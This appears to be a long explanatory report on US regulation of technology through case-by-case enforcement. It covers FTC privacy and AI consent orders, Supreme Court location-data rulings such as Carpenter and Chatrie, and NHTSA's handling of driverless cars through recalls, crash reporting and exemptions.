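Congress created the FTC in 1914 to stop unfair methods of competition, and in 1938 it also banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." Those words, in Section 5 of the FTC Act, give a company little idea of what it may do with data. The FTC explained them in two policy statements. Under the 1983 statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their choices. Under the 1980 statement, a practice is unfair mainly if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress added the unfairness test to the Act in 1994.

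The FTC could in theory write binding privacy regulations under Section 5, but a 1975 statute requires extra steps first, including hearings with cross-examination. In 1978 the agency tried to use this authority to limit television ads for sugary foods during children's programs. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) reports that The Washington Post's editorial board mocked the plan as the work of a "great national nanny" and that Congress then cut back the agency's powers. In 2022 the FTC began work on a commercial surveillance regulation, but it had not proposed a text when the administration changed in January 2025.

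The FTC made its privacy rules through individual cases. It investigates a company and drafts a complaint, and the company usually signs a consent order, often for 20 years, to avoid litigation. The agency publishes both documents. Its first internet privacy case, in 1998, was against GeoCities, a web-hosting service that had allegedly passed on members' details after promising not to. In 2005 the FTC went further and accused BJ's Wholesale Club, a retail chain, of protecting customers' card data so poorly that its security was unfair regardless of what it had promised.

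More than fifteen years of FTC privacy enforcement produced almost no court decisions, because nearly every company settled. But privacy lawyers read the complaints and orders much as they would read precedents, and advised their clients accordingly. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog called this body of settlements a common law of privacy, and concluded that it influenced company practice more than almost any privacy statute.

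The comparison with common law is weak in one respect because a settlement has no judge who hears both sides and has to answer the loser's arguments. The FTC writes the complaint alone, and the company cares about its own costs, not the rule its competitors will infer. The resulting order does make the company's next violation expensive. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of an order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order.

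### Fair notice, vague orders and repayment

The few companies that fought the FTC gave appeals courts a chance to review this system. One was Wyndham, a hotel group. Hackers broke into its computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and took the card details of more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. When the FTC sued, Wyndham objected that the agency had never published security rules for it to follow.

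The Third Circuit ruled for the FTC in 2015. Wyndham had warned that the agency would next sue supermarkets for leaving banana peels on the floor, and Judge Thomas Ambro answered that a supermarket where 619,000 customers slipped would hardly deserve immunity. Because the FTC was asking judges to apply the statute directly, the court held that Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute might cover, not of the agency's more detailed views. After the second break-in, the court said, it should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham that it might fail the statute's cost-benefit test for unfairness.

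The FTC won, but the opinion partly weakens the idea that the agency's settlements form a common law. Judge Ambro thought its past complaints could have helped Wyndham see which practices were risky. He agreed with the company, though, that consent orders were "of little use" for working out what Section 5 requires, because the companies that sign them admit no liability and the terms concern future conduct.

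LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta, fared better against the FTC in 2018. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer and exposed a file with personal details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered LabMD, which had by then stopped operating, to set up a "reasonably designed" security program. The Eleventh Circuit assumed without deciding that the lax security was unfair, but it threw out the order because it didn't tell LabMD to stop any specific practice, so a judge couldn't have determined what would violate it.

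*LabMD* was a narrow ruling about remedies, but it had a wide effect. In January 2020 the FTC's consumer protection director, Andrew Smith, wrote that the agency had made its data security orders more specific, partly because of the ruling. The newer orders require such things as yearly staff training, encryption and monitoring for intrusions. They gave companies more detail than companies had been able to get from the FTC by complaining about fair notice.

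The Supreme Court did more damage in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). A payday lender, Scott Tucker, had misled borrowers about what they would owe, and a judge had ordered him to pay $1.27 billion. For about four decades the FTC had obtained such payments under a provision that lets it ask a court for a "permanent injunction". All nine justices held that an injunction stops future conduct and does not include repayment for the past. The FTC can still recover money if a company broke a specific regulation. Otherwise it has to win an administrative case and then persuade a judge that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which is rarely so clear in privacy disputes.

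Justice Breyer pointed out that the FTC could ask Congress for broader powers. Three months later, the House passed a bill to restore them, but the Senate did not. A company that misuses data for the first time therefore often risks little more than an order to stop, unless the agency can find something other than money to take away.

### Deleting the model

The FTC found one in the models that companies build with the data. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever, which in 2017 began using face recognition to group pictures of the same person. According to the FTC, the company told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on. But from 2018 it gave that choice only to people in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union, and left the feature running for everyone else until April 2019. It also used some users' photos to train face recognition software that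 it sold to businesses, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

In January 2021 the FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum, which took effect that May. Everalbum paid nothing, but it had to delete the photos and videos of users who had closed their accounts, the numerical face profiles it had made without consent, and any face recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. It then had to confirm the deletions to the FTC in a sworn statement. Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

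The order covered whole models because developers can't easily remove one person's photos from a trained model. Training adjusts millions of numerical settings a little for each example, and no particular group of settings holds a given photo. If a company had to delete only the photos, it would keep most of what it gained by misusing them. The company's loss also grows with the model's value, so deletion can deter a company that a small fine would not. The cost of proving the violation doesn't grow in the same way, which makes the remedy attractive to an agency with a limited budget.

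An order to delete named models by a deadline is specific enough that *LabMD* is no obstacle. *AMG* may be one if the FTC asks a judge for deletion instead of getting the company to agree to it, because taking away a model to cancel a past gain looks a lot like the repayment that the justices refused to read into the word "injunction". The FTC could answer that a company that keeps using the model is still profiting from the deception, so the order stops present conduct. Judges have had little occasion to choose between the two arguments because companies have settled these cases.

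The FTC's most important face recognition case, against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, did not involve a broken promise about training. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used the technology in hundreds of stores to spot people its staff had previously suspected of shoplifting. Vendors supplied the software, and store employees filled the database with tens of thousands of images, many blurry. Staff followed, searched or publicly accused customers after false alerts, and stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In less than a week, the software reported one suspect more than 900 times, in over 130 stores as far apart as New York and Los Angeles. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy, and false alerts were more common in stores in mostly Black or Asian neighborhoods.

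The FTC charged Rite Aid with unfairness, and in December 2023 the company accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. It also agreed to delete the images and any algorithms derived from them, and to tell outside companies that had received the images to do the same. The complaint reads like a list of duties for any shop that uses the technology: testing it, using clear images, training staff and watching for errors. But it did not bind any other retailer. Rite Aid had stopped using the system more than three years before the order, and it closed its last stores in October 2025.

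### An order that lasted a year

An FTC settlement can also disappear when the commissioners change. In September 2024 the agency announced cases against five companies under the name Operation AI Comply. Reed Smith, a law firm, notes that FTC staff thought three of them involved familiar kinds of fraud, such as deceptive business opportunities. Of the other two, the case against Rytr caused more argument. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for drafting customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the software added specific details that users had not supplied, and that some users generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr settled, agreeing to stop offering any service for generating reviews. The FTC approved the order on 16 December 2024, over the dissents of two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak.

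A year later Ferguson was the agency's chairman. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told the FTC to review all its final orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025 the agency canceled the Rytr order. This was its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports that Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, were then the only members of the five-seat commission. President Trump had fired its two Democrats that March.

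The legal argument in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* is better than its political setting might suggest. The original complaint accused Rytr of giving others the means to deceive. Courts and the FTC have accepted that theory when a supplier writes the deceptive material itself, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that its customers will use the product to break the law. The complaint didn't allege that Rytr knew of any fake review, or that anyone had published one. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and printers. The analogy is imperfect, because Rytr's tool, unlike a pencil, could make up details about a product the user had never tried. But an agency that wants to ban a service should at least have to show that someone misused it.

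How the order ended matters more for privacy law than the merits of the case. The FTC Act lets the agency reopen an order if the facts or the law have changed, or if the public interest requires it. Normally the agency must first explain the proposed change to the company and allow 30 days for an answer. Rytr waived that step, since it had no reason to object to losing its restrictions. No judge reviewed the decision, and consumers who had benefited from the order had no say. A regulation would have been harder to remove. The Action Plan's review covers every final order, so in principle it includes Everalbum's and Rite Aid's.

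Ferguson's FTC has kept pursuing companies that lie about AI. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when tests found it was 53% accurate on general writing. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which agreed to pay $930,000 in total for falsely claiming to offer "Active Listening", an AI-powered marketing service that would target ads using people's conversations. The firms were penalized for deceiving their customers about surveillance they couldn't deliver. The FTC would have had a harder case if the service had worked and the firms had disclosed it in the fine print.

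The agency has also used its power to demand information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children who use them. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) links the October 2026 subpoenas to growing public concern about the most capable models.

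The FTC has a clearer mandate to protect children's data, because a 1998 statute lets it write binding rules on the subject through ordinary notice and comment. When it revised those rules in 2025, it explained that an online service needs separate parental consent before disclosing a child's data to another company to train AI. No equivalent federal rule covers adults' data.

### A policy statement aimed at the states

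In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its AI system's answers to serve undisclosed ideological aims (FTC, 2026). The agency's earlier AI work, by contrast, mostly concerned false claims about what a product could do (Inside Privacy, 2026).

Trump had ordered the statement in his December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, which gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models (Moriarty, 2026). The FTC published its proposal on 1 July, months late. The proposal singles out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which the agency accuses of pressing companies to alter their models' output for ideological ends. Colorado has revised the act since the executive order (Arnold & Porter, 2026). The FTC's two commissioners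 both voted to take comments until the end of July, and the agency does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

The FTC's policy statement on deceptive AI would have much less authority than its 1980 and 1983 statements. *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026), from the technology policy group TechFreedom, argues that the earlier statements summarized cases that courts and commissioners had already decided. None of the FTC's consumer protection cases on AI appears to have reached a decision on the merits, so the agency has no such decisions to summarize and can only predict how old principles will apply. The FTC has also settled privacy cases for 28 years, which has given it much experience but little law to cite.

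The claim about state law is weaker still. A policy statement can't override a state statute by itself, so a judge would have to find that Section 5 already does. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to a federal agency's assertion that its drug-labeling rules displaced state law, partly because the agency had not asked for comments on it. The FTC has asked for comments. But its theory concerns undisclosed aims, so a developer could obey both the state and the FTC by telling its users that it adjusts its model to comply with Colorado law, and a court would have little conflict to resolve.

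### A narrow rule for phone records

Police normally conduct a "search" under the Fourth Amendment when they intrude on something a person reasonably expects to keep private, and a search for evidence usually requires a warrant. In 1970s cases about bank records and dialed phone numbers, the Supreme Court held that people cannot reasonably expect privacy in information they hand to a company. Under this third-party doctrine, police could get the records without a warrant.

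Phones made the third-party doctrine much more powerful, because a phone constantly connects to nearby cell towers and the carrier keeps a log. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a string of store robberies used these logs to place Timothy Carpenter near the scenes. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a five-justice majority, held that getting seven days of these records was a search and that the doctrine did not apply. He reasoned that a phone goes nearly everywhere its owner goes, and that the records let police reconstruct anyone's movements years afterward.

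Roberts called the decision "a narrow one". The Court expressed no view on periods shorter than seven days, real-time phone tracking, or "tower dumps", in which police get a list of every phone that connected to a tower during some interval. It did not question the use of ordinary security cameras or consider national security. These exclusions were reasonable, since nobody had argued those questions in Carpenter's case, but they covered most of what police wanted to do next.

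### Courts, prosecutors and Google

Lower courts soon read *Carpenter* in different ways. In June 2021 the Fourth Circuit applied it to Baltimore's surveillance planes, which photographed most of the city during the day, and held by eight votes to seven that the police were conducting a search. Three weeks later the Seventh Circuit held that pointing cameras at a man's house for 18 months was not a search. Its judges said they were uneasy about where that reasoning led, but thought any change should come from the Supreme Court or Congress.

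The most contested technique was the geofence warrant. Police who have a crime scene but no suspect draw a line around the place on a map and demand data on every device inside it at the relevant time. Google was the obvious company to ask because hundreds of millions of people had turned on its Location History service, which recorded where their phones were about every two minutes. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

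Congress had not written a procedure for these warrants, so Google worked one out with law enforcement officials, including Justice Department computer-crime lawyers. Google would first hand over anonymous data on all the phones inside the line. The police would pick some of those phones and get a longer record of where they had been, inside and outside the line. They would then choose a smaller group and get the owners' names. A magistrate approved the process once, at the start, and the police and Google then decided between themselves whose data to disclose.

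Since 2015, the Justice Department has also required its own agents to get a warrant, with some exceptions, before using a device that imitates a cell tower to locate a phone. The policy covers part of the real-time tracking that *Carpenter* left open, but defendants can't enforce it in court. The department was less protective in its legal arguments, telling judges that police needed no warrant for a few hours of Location History.

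Appeals courts split over police access to Google location data in the summer of 2024. In July a Fourth Circuit panel held that Okello Chatrie, a convicted bank robber, had no reasonable expectation of privacy in two hours of location data he had shared with Google. In August the Fifth Circuit held that collecting such data was a search, and that geofence warrants were "general warrants", the open-ended kind that the Fourth Amendment forbids. Police in Virginia could therefore collect the data without a warrant, while police in Texas could not use a geofence warrant to get it. In practice Google required a warrant everywhere, so its policy gave Virginians more protection than the court did.

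The full Fourth Circuit then reheard Chatrie's case, divided seven to seven on whether there had been a search, and upheld the trial judge's ruling in a single sentence. According to the Fourth Circuit opinion on FindLaw, the trial judge had found that the warrant "plainly violate[d]" the Constitution but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception, which lets prosecutors use evidence from a defective warrant if the officers reasonably relied on it. The exception is one reason the law on new police technology develops slowly. Judges who expect the evidence to come in either way can skip the constitutional question, and defendants have less to gain by raising it.

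Google ended the practice before the justices ruled on it. From July 2025 it stored Location History on users' devices instead of its servers, and it told the Supreme Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber had also received such warrants, but Google was the only company known to respond. Its product decision, which it made on its own and could reverse, largely shut down a technique that police had used thousands of times a year.

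### *Chatrie* answers one question

In the robbery, on 20 May 2019 in Midlothian, Virginia, a man forced a credit union manager to open a safe and left with $195,000. Police got a warrant for location data from phones inside a circle with a radius of 150 meters, which also included a church. Google produced anonymous data on 19 phones, then records covering a longer period for nine of them, and finally three names, including Chatrie's.

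On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, six Supreme Court justices agreed that police conducted a search when they obtained Location History data. Justice Kagan wrote for five of them and compared the data with the records in *Carpenter*. The *Carpenter* records located a phone about 101 times a day, to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. Location History located it around 720 times a day, to within about 20 meters, and could show which floor of a building it was on. Users also consulted the data themselves, much like a diary.

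The government argued that two hours was too short to reveal much. Kagan replied that two hours could include a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that the Court's leading wiretap case had involved only 18 minutes of recordings. She also thought a time limit would be unworkable, asking whether an officer limited to six hours could request six, wait 30 minutes and request six more. The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on. Kagan noted that Google had prompted people repeatedly and had warned Android users that their devices wouldn't "work correctly" without it. Nearly everything on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in, she wrote, so the government's approach would also leave email and photos exposed.

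The Court did not decide whether the warrant was good enough. Kagan sent that question back to the Fourth Circuit, as the Court had done with the open questions in the NetChoice cases. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would also have held that at least the later stages were unlawful, because the warrant gave officers no criteria for choosing whom to examine more closely. She pointed out that the police had at first asked for further data on all 19 phones. They narrowed the request only because Google insisted, which left the company's lawyers to do a magistrate's job of limiting the search.

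Justice Alito's dissent argued that the decision was unnecessary and too late. Officers had relied on a warrant, so he thought the good-faith exception, which the Court had declined to consider, would almost certainly keep the evidence in. He called the procedure "now-obsolete" because of Google's change, and he reminded the majority of the warning about new technology that the justices had repeated in the TikTok case. He is right about obsolescence as far as Google's data goes. But if the Court always waited for a technique that was still in use and a defendant who was sure to benefit, it might never rule, because the exception helps the government most when the law is unsettled. For that reason, the 1984 case that established the exception allows judges to decide the constitutional question first.

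*Chatrie* settles a narrow question, but its reasoning is broad. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) says that it significantly extends *Carpenter* while leaving other important questions to lower courts. The justices did not address the Fifth Circuit's view that no geofence warrant can be valid, so that view remains the law in its three states. Elsewhere, magistrates have to decide what makes a geofence warrant valid. But Kagan's reasoning about ordinary phone use could apply to far more than location. People tell AI chatbots things they would once have put in a diary, and the conversations usually sit on a company's servers. A defendant whose chat logs the police had obtained without a warrant would cite *Chatrie*.

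Police can also buy data. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for location data that anyone could buy from a broker. *Chatrie* concerned data that Google had to hand over, and at one point Kagan describes the intrusion as happening when police "demand the information", so agencies can still argue that they don't need a warrant to buy data. The FTC could have helped limit such sales. In late 2024 it accused Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which sold location data to government agencies, of collecting that data without proper consent. The resulting order bars them from selling data about sensitive places, but with limited exceptions that include national security and law enforcement.

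### Face recognition under both systems

The FTC had investigators, subpoena power and a statute broad enough to cover almost any business. No agency had a comparable role for police searches, so whoever happened to control a case or a database decided the privacy questions.

| | Consumer data | Police searches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the law | Section 5 of the FTC Act | The Fourth Amendment |
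| Who decided while it was unclear | The FTC, through complaints and consent orders | Lower courts, the Justice Department and Google |
| Usual result of a violation | An order to change, often without payment | Exclusion of the evidence, unless officers acted in good faith |
| Who can reverse the rule | A new majority at the FTC, for its own orders | The Supreme Court, for its own rulings |
| Main limits on face recognition | Orders against individual companies | State laws, local policies and settlements |

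Both the FTC and narrow court rulings have governed face recognition, and the FTC did better at first. It acted against a company that trained on photos without consent and another that used faulty software on its customers. In December 2024 it added a third, IntelliVision, which had claimed without sufficient evidence that its software was free of racial and gender bias. A careful company can learn a good deal from these cases, but they took years, and a careless company could ignore them until the FTC acted against it.

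The Supreme Court has not decided whether police conduct a search when they run a face through a database. Its phone rulings may not help much, because people show their faces in public and *Carpenter* did not question the use of conventional cameras. Matching one photo of a suspect against mugshots is hard to call a search under those rulings. A network of cameras that recognized everyone and logged where they went would be much closer to Location History, and the Baltimore ruling would support a challenge. Most disputes fall between those two examples, and defendants often don't learn that police used the software at all. In 2023, a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give one defendant details of the system and its error rates.

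Local settlements and state legislatures have done more. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a watch theft after face recognition software wrongly matched his driver's license photo to a blurry image from a shop camera. He sued, and in 2024 the city agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone on a face recognition result alone. Montana passed a law in 2023 that generally requires a warrant for face recognition searches. These protections apply only in Detroit and Montana, while federal agents answer mainly to their own departments' policies.

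An Illinois law has reached further than either system. The 2008 statute requires companies to get consent before collecting face scans and lets people sue those that don't. Clearview AI copied billions of photos from the internet to build a face search engine, and sold access to police. In 2022 it settled a suit under the Illinois law by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies nationwide and to keep it from Illinois police for five years. The law had also influenced Everalbum years before the FTC stepped in. The company gave American users a choice about face recognition in only three states, all of which had statutes on biometric data.

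## How have driverless cars been regulated without a driverless-car statute?

Congress gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) more power over cars than it gave the FTC over personal data. Under a 1966 statute, NHTSA can write binding vehicle standards, order recalls and demand information from manufacturers. But Congress wrote that law for cars with a person at the wheel, and it has passed no statute on driverless ones. NHTSA first issued a letter and voluntary guidance, then orders and exemptions, and in 2026 it proposed changes to several of its binding standards.

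### Cars that manufacturers certify themselves

NHTSA's binding rules are the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags. A manufacturer needs no approval before selling a new model. It certifies that the car meets every applicable standard, and NHTSA can test the car later. In the European Union, a national authority must approve a model first.

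None of the standards covers how well a car drives itself. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does all the driving within its operating limits. A company that installs one in an ordinary car, with a steering wheel and pedals, can certify the car and put it on the road without NHTSA's permission. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs its fleet this way. Zoox, an Amazon company, needs permission because its four-seat vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. Whether a company needs federal permission therefore depends on the car's physical equipment, although most of the risk to other people on the road comes from its software.

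In 2022 Zoox certified that its own vehicle met federal safety standards instead of seeking an exemption, and NHTSA investigated whether it was entitled to do so. The agency closed the investigation in August 2025, when it gave Zoox an exemption for demonstrations and the company agreed to remove or cover the labels stating that its vehicles complied.

When an ADS drives badly, NHTSA's main tool is the recall. It can order one if a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk, though manufacturers often start recalls themselves. The repair is usually a software update, which can reach a whole fleet much faster than a new part. In July 2026 Zoox recalled the software in all 105 of its vehicles on public roads after one of them had trouble in heavy smoke. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo had recently recalled thousands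 of cars because some had driven through construction zones at speed. But a recall comes after something has gone wrong, and NHTSA doesn't approve the new software before the company installs it.

States license drivers, register vehicles, enforce traffic laws and regulate insurance. When the driver is software, the division of authority between the states and NHTSA is unclear.

### Can software be a driver?

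In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how the standards would apply to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's regulations defined the driver as the occupant sitting behind the steering controls, and Google's car would have no such person. In February 2016 the agency's chief counsel, Paul Hemmersbaugh, replied that he would treat the self-driving system as the driver. He wrote that it was more reasonable to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

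This did not make Google's car legal. NHTSA also needed a way to check that the car met each standard, and it had no test for whether software could detect what a mirror shows a person. The brake standard was a bigger obstacle because it required a foot control, which the software could not use even if it counted as the driver. For such requirements, Google would have to seek an exemption or wait for a new rule.

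Hemmersbaugh's reading was generous, because the definition referred to an occupant. *Kisor* narrowed deference to agencies' readings of their own regulations, so a court might well reject his interpretation. No court reviewed it, and Google's project gave up the design in 2017.

### Guidance that developers could ignore

In September 2016 the Obama administration published a federal policy that asked developers to send NHTSA a safety assessment covering 15 topics. The administration also raised the idea of approving automated vehicles before sale, which would have required a new statute. A year later the Trump administration replaced the policy with shorter guidance that listed 12 topics and made clear that submission was voluntary. It also urged states not to turn the guidance into law.

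The 2017 guidance invited companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments. By March 2026, 33 companies had provided one and 24 of these were public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). The companies chose what to disclose, and NHTSA did not grade the assessments. Parrillo found that guidance puts the most pressure on companies that need an agency's approval. A developer with an ordinary car needed none, which explains why these documents had so little force.

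Letters about dangerous conduct get more attention because NHTSA can follow them with an investigation. On 8 July 2026 it wrote to developers about driverless cars that get in the way of police, fire trucks and ambulances. The agency warned that a vehicle that can't deal safely with first responders "is a danger to the general public", as quoted in Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. That wording is close to the legal test for a defect, so developers could read it as a threat of recalls.

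In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration proposed AV STEP, a voluntary program. To make it more attractive, companies that accepted extra oversight could get exemptions from the standards. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. Covington (2026), a law firm, notes that companies and safety advocates had both criticized the program for being voluntary. Companies suggested that few would join, and advocates thought it was too weak.

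By then the second Trump administration had its own framework, announced on 24 April 2025. Its three principles are to keep current operations safe, remove unnecessary barriers, and enable commercial deployment. On the same day, NHTSA amended its crash-reporting order and widened access to exemptions, which affected companies immediately.

### The order to report crashes

Before 2021, NHTSA often learned about crashes involving automated vehicles from the news. In June 2021 it issued a Standing General Order requiring named manufacturers and operators to report them. The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed while a person supervises. A company must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it. NHTSA issued the order under its power to demand information, so it did not need notice and comment.

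Companies can face penalties for incomplete reports. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million under a consent order and accepted additional reporting duties.

The April 2025 amendment exempted some minor crashes from reporting, ended duplicate reports of the same crash and stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. Between June 2025, when the amendment took effect, and the end of that year, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving ADS and 787 involving Level 2 systems. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency's follow-up with companies contributed to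 seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026. The investigation and recall totals combine both kinds of system, so they don't show how many involved driverless cars. The crash counts don't measure safety, because NHTSA doesn't collect each fleet's mileage under the order.

In May 2026, for example, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, whose driverless system had crashed several times in Texas. NHTSA staff reviewed Avride's reports and video of several incidents, and found that the crashes raised questions about how the system changed lanes and responded to other vehicles and to objects partly blocking its lane. NHTSA provided this useful oversight without a standard for any of those maneuvers. But the agency has to prove a defect case by case, and other companies learn only what Avride did wrong.

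NHTSA is drafting a regulation to replace the order, which would make the reporting duty harder for a later administration to drop.

### Exemptions that work like licenses

NHTSA's demonstration exemptions let companies use vehicles for research and other noncommercial purposes even if the vehicles don't meet federal safety standards. From 2016 through 2025, the agency issued them for more than 460 imported vehicles with automated driving systems, in projects across 31 states. Vehicles built in the United States weren't eligible because the agency's regulations covered only imports. In April 2025, its chief counsel announced in an open letter that NHTSA would consider them too, and it has since granted such requests. As of July 2026, it was still drafting a regulation to cover these vehicles.

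A general exemption lets a company sell the vehicles or charge for rides, but it is harder to get. NHTSA must publish the application, take comments and find that an exemption serves the public interest. The applicant must also qualify on one of four grounds in the statute, such as showing that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. The statute caps most of these exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA granted the first one for a vehicle with an automated driving system to Nuro in February 2020, for a small delivery vehicle that carries no people. General Motors applied in 2022 for a Cruise shuttle with no steering wheel and withdrew the application in 2024 before NHTSA decided on it.

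NHTSA blames some of the delay on its practice of fixing an exemption's conditions for the life of the vehicles. Conditions that suit a few slow cars in one neighborhood won't suit the same cars after two years of software updates, so staff had been trying to foresee those updates. Since June 2025, an exemption can include a permanent condition that the company obey "operational authorizations", which NHTSA issues separately and can revise as the technology changes or problems appear.

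The statute allows exemptions on terms the Transportation Secretary considers appropriate. It does not explicitly provide for changing those terms later, but NHTSA reasoned that nothing in it requires them to stay the same. That reading is plausible, and it should hold up better than most agency interpretations under *Loper Bright* because Congress expressly left the terms to the Secretary's judgment. In effect, it gives NHTSA a licensing system for vehicles without manual controls. The public can comment on a company's application, but the new method, as NHTSA describes it, has no comment stage when the agency later lets the company drive faster or in more cities.

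Zoox was the first robotaxi company to benefit. NHTSA (2026) exempted its vehicle from parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, mirrors, brakes and crash protection, from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years, or 5,000 in all. The Eno Center for Transportation's summer 2026 *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* gives the cap as 2,500 vehicles for two years, which could be misread as the total. Zoox had 105 vehicles on public roads, far below either limit.

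More than a hundred people and groups had commented on the application. Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several disability organizations supported it, while labor unions were critical. Besides NHTSA's approval, Zoox still had to meet Nevada's and California's requirements before it could charge passengers in Las Vegas and San Francisco, according to Smart Cities Dive.

### Rewriting the standards

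Each exemption is temporary and covers one company, so NHTSA has begun to rewrite the standards themselves. The changes below would apply only to ADS-equipped vehicles without manual driving controls.

| Standard | What it requires now | Proposed change | Proposed in 2026 on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FMVSS 102 | A display of gear positions in the driver's view | No display | 16 March |
| FMVSS 103 and 104 | Windshield defrosting and wiping systems | Neither standard applies | 16 March |
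| FMVSS 110 | A tire information label on the driver's side | A label on the left side | 1 April |
| FMVSS 135 | Brakes that a person works by hand or foot | No manual control, but the same stopping distances | 26 June |

These are proposals, although some reports described the brake change as finished. One article was headlined *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (Claims Journal, 2026), and the Eno Center wrote that NHTSA had released updates to the standard. Comments on the brake proposal were open until 27 July, and *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) still listed all five standards among unfinished rulemakings in September. Until NHTSA issues a final rule, a manufacturer that leaves out the brake pedal needs an exemption, as Google would have needed in 2016. By March 2026 the agency had finished only one rule on automated vehicles,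 a 2022 change to crash-protection standards, and it is behind on many rules that Congress has ordered.

Most of the changes are hard to object to, since wipers don't help a car that has no driver looking through the windshield. Together, though, they would remove the strongest control NHTSA has over how driverless cars operate. The agency expects that companies may no longer need individual exemptions once it has updated the standards. A manufacturer could then certify a car without pedals just as Waymo certifies an ordinary one, and the cap of 2,500, the public-interest finding and the revisable authorizations would not apply.

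A standard for how the cars drive could replace that control. On 10 March 2026 NHTSA announced that it was starting work on performance requirements for ADS. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that the agency wants to identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, and to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. This is difficult because the law requires a standard to be practicable and objective. An objective test of whether a car responds sensibly to a police officer waving traffic around a fire is much harder to write than one for stopping distance. Manufacturers certify their own cars, so the result can't depend on an official's judgment.

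NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million research consortium with an affiliate of the engineering society SAE to gather data for the standards. Counting from July 2026, the research would end in mid-2029, several months after Morrison's deadline, so he would have to act on partial results. In September the agency was still preparing an advance notice, which asks the public for ideas before the agency proposes a rule. It had already published one on ADS safety in December 2020 and was still analyzing the comments in March 2026. If NHTSA finalizes the pedal and wiper changes years before a driving standard, recalls and state permits will be the main limits on the new cars until that standard is in place.

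On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted a global technical regulation on automated driving systems, with votes from the United States, China, Japan and European countries. It would require a manufacturer to have a safety management system, submit a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe) and monitor its vehicles after deployment. The regulation binds no one in the United States unless NHTSA adopts it through its own rulemaking, a process Covington calls lengthy and uncertain. Part of the difficulty is that someone has to judge whether a safety case is convincing, which suits countries that approve cars before sale better than the United States, where manufacturers certify their own.

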